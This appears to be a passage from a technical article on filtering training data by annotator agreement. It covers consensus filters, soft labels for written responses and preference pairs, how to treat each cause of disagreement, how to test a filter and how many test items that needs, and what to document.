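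They also tested a filter that works much like a consensus rule. A larger model had three tries to reproduce each query from its question, and the filter rejected the pair if all three failed. This caught 93% of the incorrect pairs but kept under 10% of the correct ones. A model they trained to score whether the question and query matched caught 71% of the incorrect pairs and kept 93% of the correct ones. Checking whether an answer was acceptable lost far fewer good examples than requiring another model to produce the same answer.

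A separate class is simpler than a list of answers. It fits when evaluators can agree that a case is unclear and the finished system can act on that, perhaps by asking the user a question or alerting a moderator. The class needs enough examples for a model to learn it and a good definition, without which annotators may use it to avoid hard decisions. Later developers can merge it into another class, as happened to the "Needs Caution" label from Aegis.

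### When the target is a written response

Soft labels work directly when a language model's output is a single label. The model already assigns a probability to each possible next word, so training can aim for 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe". This doesn't carry over to full responses, because averaging an answer and a refusal word by word doesn't produce sensible text.

A developer can instead train on several responses in proportion to their support. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the underlying result for labels. If training draws a label $y$ at random from the annotators' votes $p$, and the model gives it probability $q_y$, the expected loss is

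$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log q_y\right] = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

which is exactly the soft-label loss. The same algebra applies if each $k$ is a whole written response.

Training on several different responses to the same request works well if they differ harmlessly, for instance in length or format. It works badly for borderline requests. If 70% of the target responses answer a request and 30% refuse it, a model that fits them perfectly will randomly answer 70% of the time. A user who tries three times then has a 97% chance of getting an answer. If the evaluators would accept partial help, someone has to write a partial answer and use that as the target.

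Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that drawing a new label on every pass through the data worked as well as using soft labels, and that results got steadily worse the more passes each drawn label was kept for. They tested only image labels, but the finding matters for text because fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few passes, which leaves little chance to draw again. Putting several responses to the same prompt in the dataset is therefore probably safer than drawing one.

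Preference pairs accept soft labels more easily. If 70% of people prefer the first response and $\Delta$ is its score minus the other response's score, the usual loss becomes

$$L(\Delta) = -0.7\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - 0.3\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

The loss is smallest at $\Delta = \log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. An even split gives a target of zero, so the reward model learns to score the responses equally.

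DPO multiplies the change in the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities by $\beta$, which is often 0.1, so the same target of 0.85 requires a change of about 8.5. That change multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by nearly 5,000 compared with before training. A soft label therefore limits the change, but it doesn't make the model write the two kinds of response in a ratio of 70 to 30.

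### Matching the treatment to the cause

In the earlier example of 1,000 items, a unanimity rule with three judges rejected 301: about 100 clear ones, 126 that leaned one way and 75 that divided judges evenly. Suppose reviewers read all the rejected items, which is feasible with so few, and sort them by cause. The counts in the last column are invented, except for the 100 slips, which are the clear items.

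| Cause of disagreement | Treatment | How the treatment can fail | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator slipped | Ask for a second look and use the corrected label | Evaluators repeat a shared mistake | 100 |
| Hard question with one answer | Send it to an expert or check it with a tool | The expert's convention passes for fact | 30 |
| Vague instructions | Write a rule and relabel | The rule doesn't cover the next case | 40 |
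| Missing information | Add it, or make a clarifying question the target | The model asks when it should answer | 46 |
| Two readings | Store both answers or use a separate class | Most such cases go unnoticed | 35 |
| Different values | Use soft labels or separate votes, unless policy settles the case | The panel is small or unlike the users | 40 |
| Nothing worth learning | Delete | Deletions cluster in one category | 10 |

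Only ten of the 301 items need deleting. If each item takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about ten hours. With 300,000 rejected items, the developer would have to inspect a sample and decide how to treat each group of similar items.

More votes alone wouldn't sort the items. If two more judges voted on each of the 301, about 151 would end with a vote of four to one. Only about 86 of these would be clear items, with about 47 leaning items and 19 that divide judges evenly.

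Soft labels are also inaccurate if the developer collects new votes only for the rejected items. Of the 200 leaning items, the 74 that passed the filter are 93% "yes". The 126 rejected items average 57% "yes" in their original votes, which brings the whole group to the correct 70%. But if the developer replaces those votes with new ones, the rejected items will average 70% and the whole group 78%, which is no better than majority voting. The simplest fix is to use the original three votes for every item.

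### A test before adopting a filter

A developer can find out whether a filter is harmful by training the same model on four versions of the data:

| Version | Examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | The 699 that passed the filter | Unanimous vote |
| Majority | A random 699 of the 1,000 | Majority vote |
| Soft | The same random 699 | Share of votes |
| Full | All 1,000 | Majority vote |

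The majority version also serves as the random subset that several studies of filtering left out. Comparing it with the unanimous version shows the effect of choosing examples by agreement, and comparing it with the soft version shows the effect of the labels. The full version shows how much performance is lost by using a smaller dataset.

Each version needs several training runs. In Singh and colleagues' experiment on difficult images, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across ten runs with the same labels. Two single runs would therefore differ by five points or more about 15% of the time by chance. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.6 points.

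The test examples should come from the unfiltered data, or better, from real use, with labels from people who were not part of the filter. The source of the test labels can change which network scores higher. On the contested synthetic digits in Pavlovic and colleagues' study, a network trained on model-written labels scored 88.0% against labels from the same source, while one trained on soft human labels scored 59.4%. Against the human majority, the first scored 56.3% and the second 65.1%.

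The developer should report accuracy and calibration separately for agreed and contested test items. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* finds that most papers on learning from disagreement still score their methods only against single labels, and it recommends scoring against the annotators' votes as well. Kang and Mussmann add that how closely predictions match the votes measures calibration and not the quality of decisions, so neither score can replace the other. For safety data, the developer should also report how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses acceptable ones, because a filter could lower one error rate and raise the other without changing the total.

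If the unanimous version does as well as the majority version on contested items and is no more overconfident, the developer can fairly safely delete contested examples. If it does worse, some of those examples were worth keeping. If the soft version also does better than the majority version, the contested examples should be kept with soft labels.

### How many contested test items

Suppose both models answer the same $n$ test items, exactly one of them is right on a share $\psi$ of those items, and the true difference in accuracy is $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly

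$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\psi}{d^2}$$

For a five-point difference, $d$ is 0.05:

| Items on which exactly one model is right | Contested test items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 630 |
| 30% | about 940 |

A small pilot test can estimate $\psi$. If $\psi$ is 20% and about 30% of the data is contested, a random test set needs around 2,100 items to include 630 contested ones. The developer can save effort by deliberately selecting contested items, then weighting the results when calculating overall accuracy. A safety test needs about 630 contested requests that the model should answer and another 630 that it should refuse, because each kind of error has its own rate.

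By this formula, the RA-DPO experiment, with 266 contested posts, could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more. Filtered and unfiltered training differed by at most four points on those posts, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

Unreliable test labels increase the number of test items needed. If 70% of people would say "yes" to each item, the majority of three annotators matches the wider majority only 78% of the time. A true five-point difference then measures as only 2.8 points, and the test needs about 1,900 items instead of 630. With seven annotators per item, it needs about 1,100. Extra votes are therefore often more useful in the test set than in the training set.

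### What to document

Anyone who reuses a filtered dataset needs enough information to repeat this test. Documentation can't be taken for granted. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) audited what machine-learning papers report about their labels. For three of the 103 papers that involved human labelling, the auditors couldn't tell whether the labels had trained the model or only evaluated it. A filtered dataset's documentation should report:

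- how many examples entered the filter and how many it removed, broken down by category and original label
- the exact voting rule, including thresholds, ties and "unsure" answers
- who or what the evaluators were, with model versions, instructions and the recruitment of human annotators
- every vote on every example, with anonymous evaluator numbers where privacy allows
- how many rejects and accepted examples people inspected, and what caused the disagreements
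- the treatment of each group of contested examples, including any later relabelling
- whether the test set went through the same filter
- results on agreed and contested test items, with the number of each and the number of training runs

The rejected examples are worth publishing in a separate file, or at least storing. If the policy changes or a better evaluator becomes available, the developer can treat them differently without generating and labeling them again.
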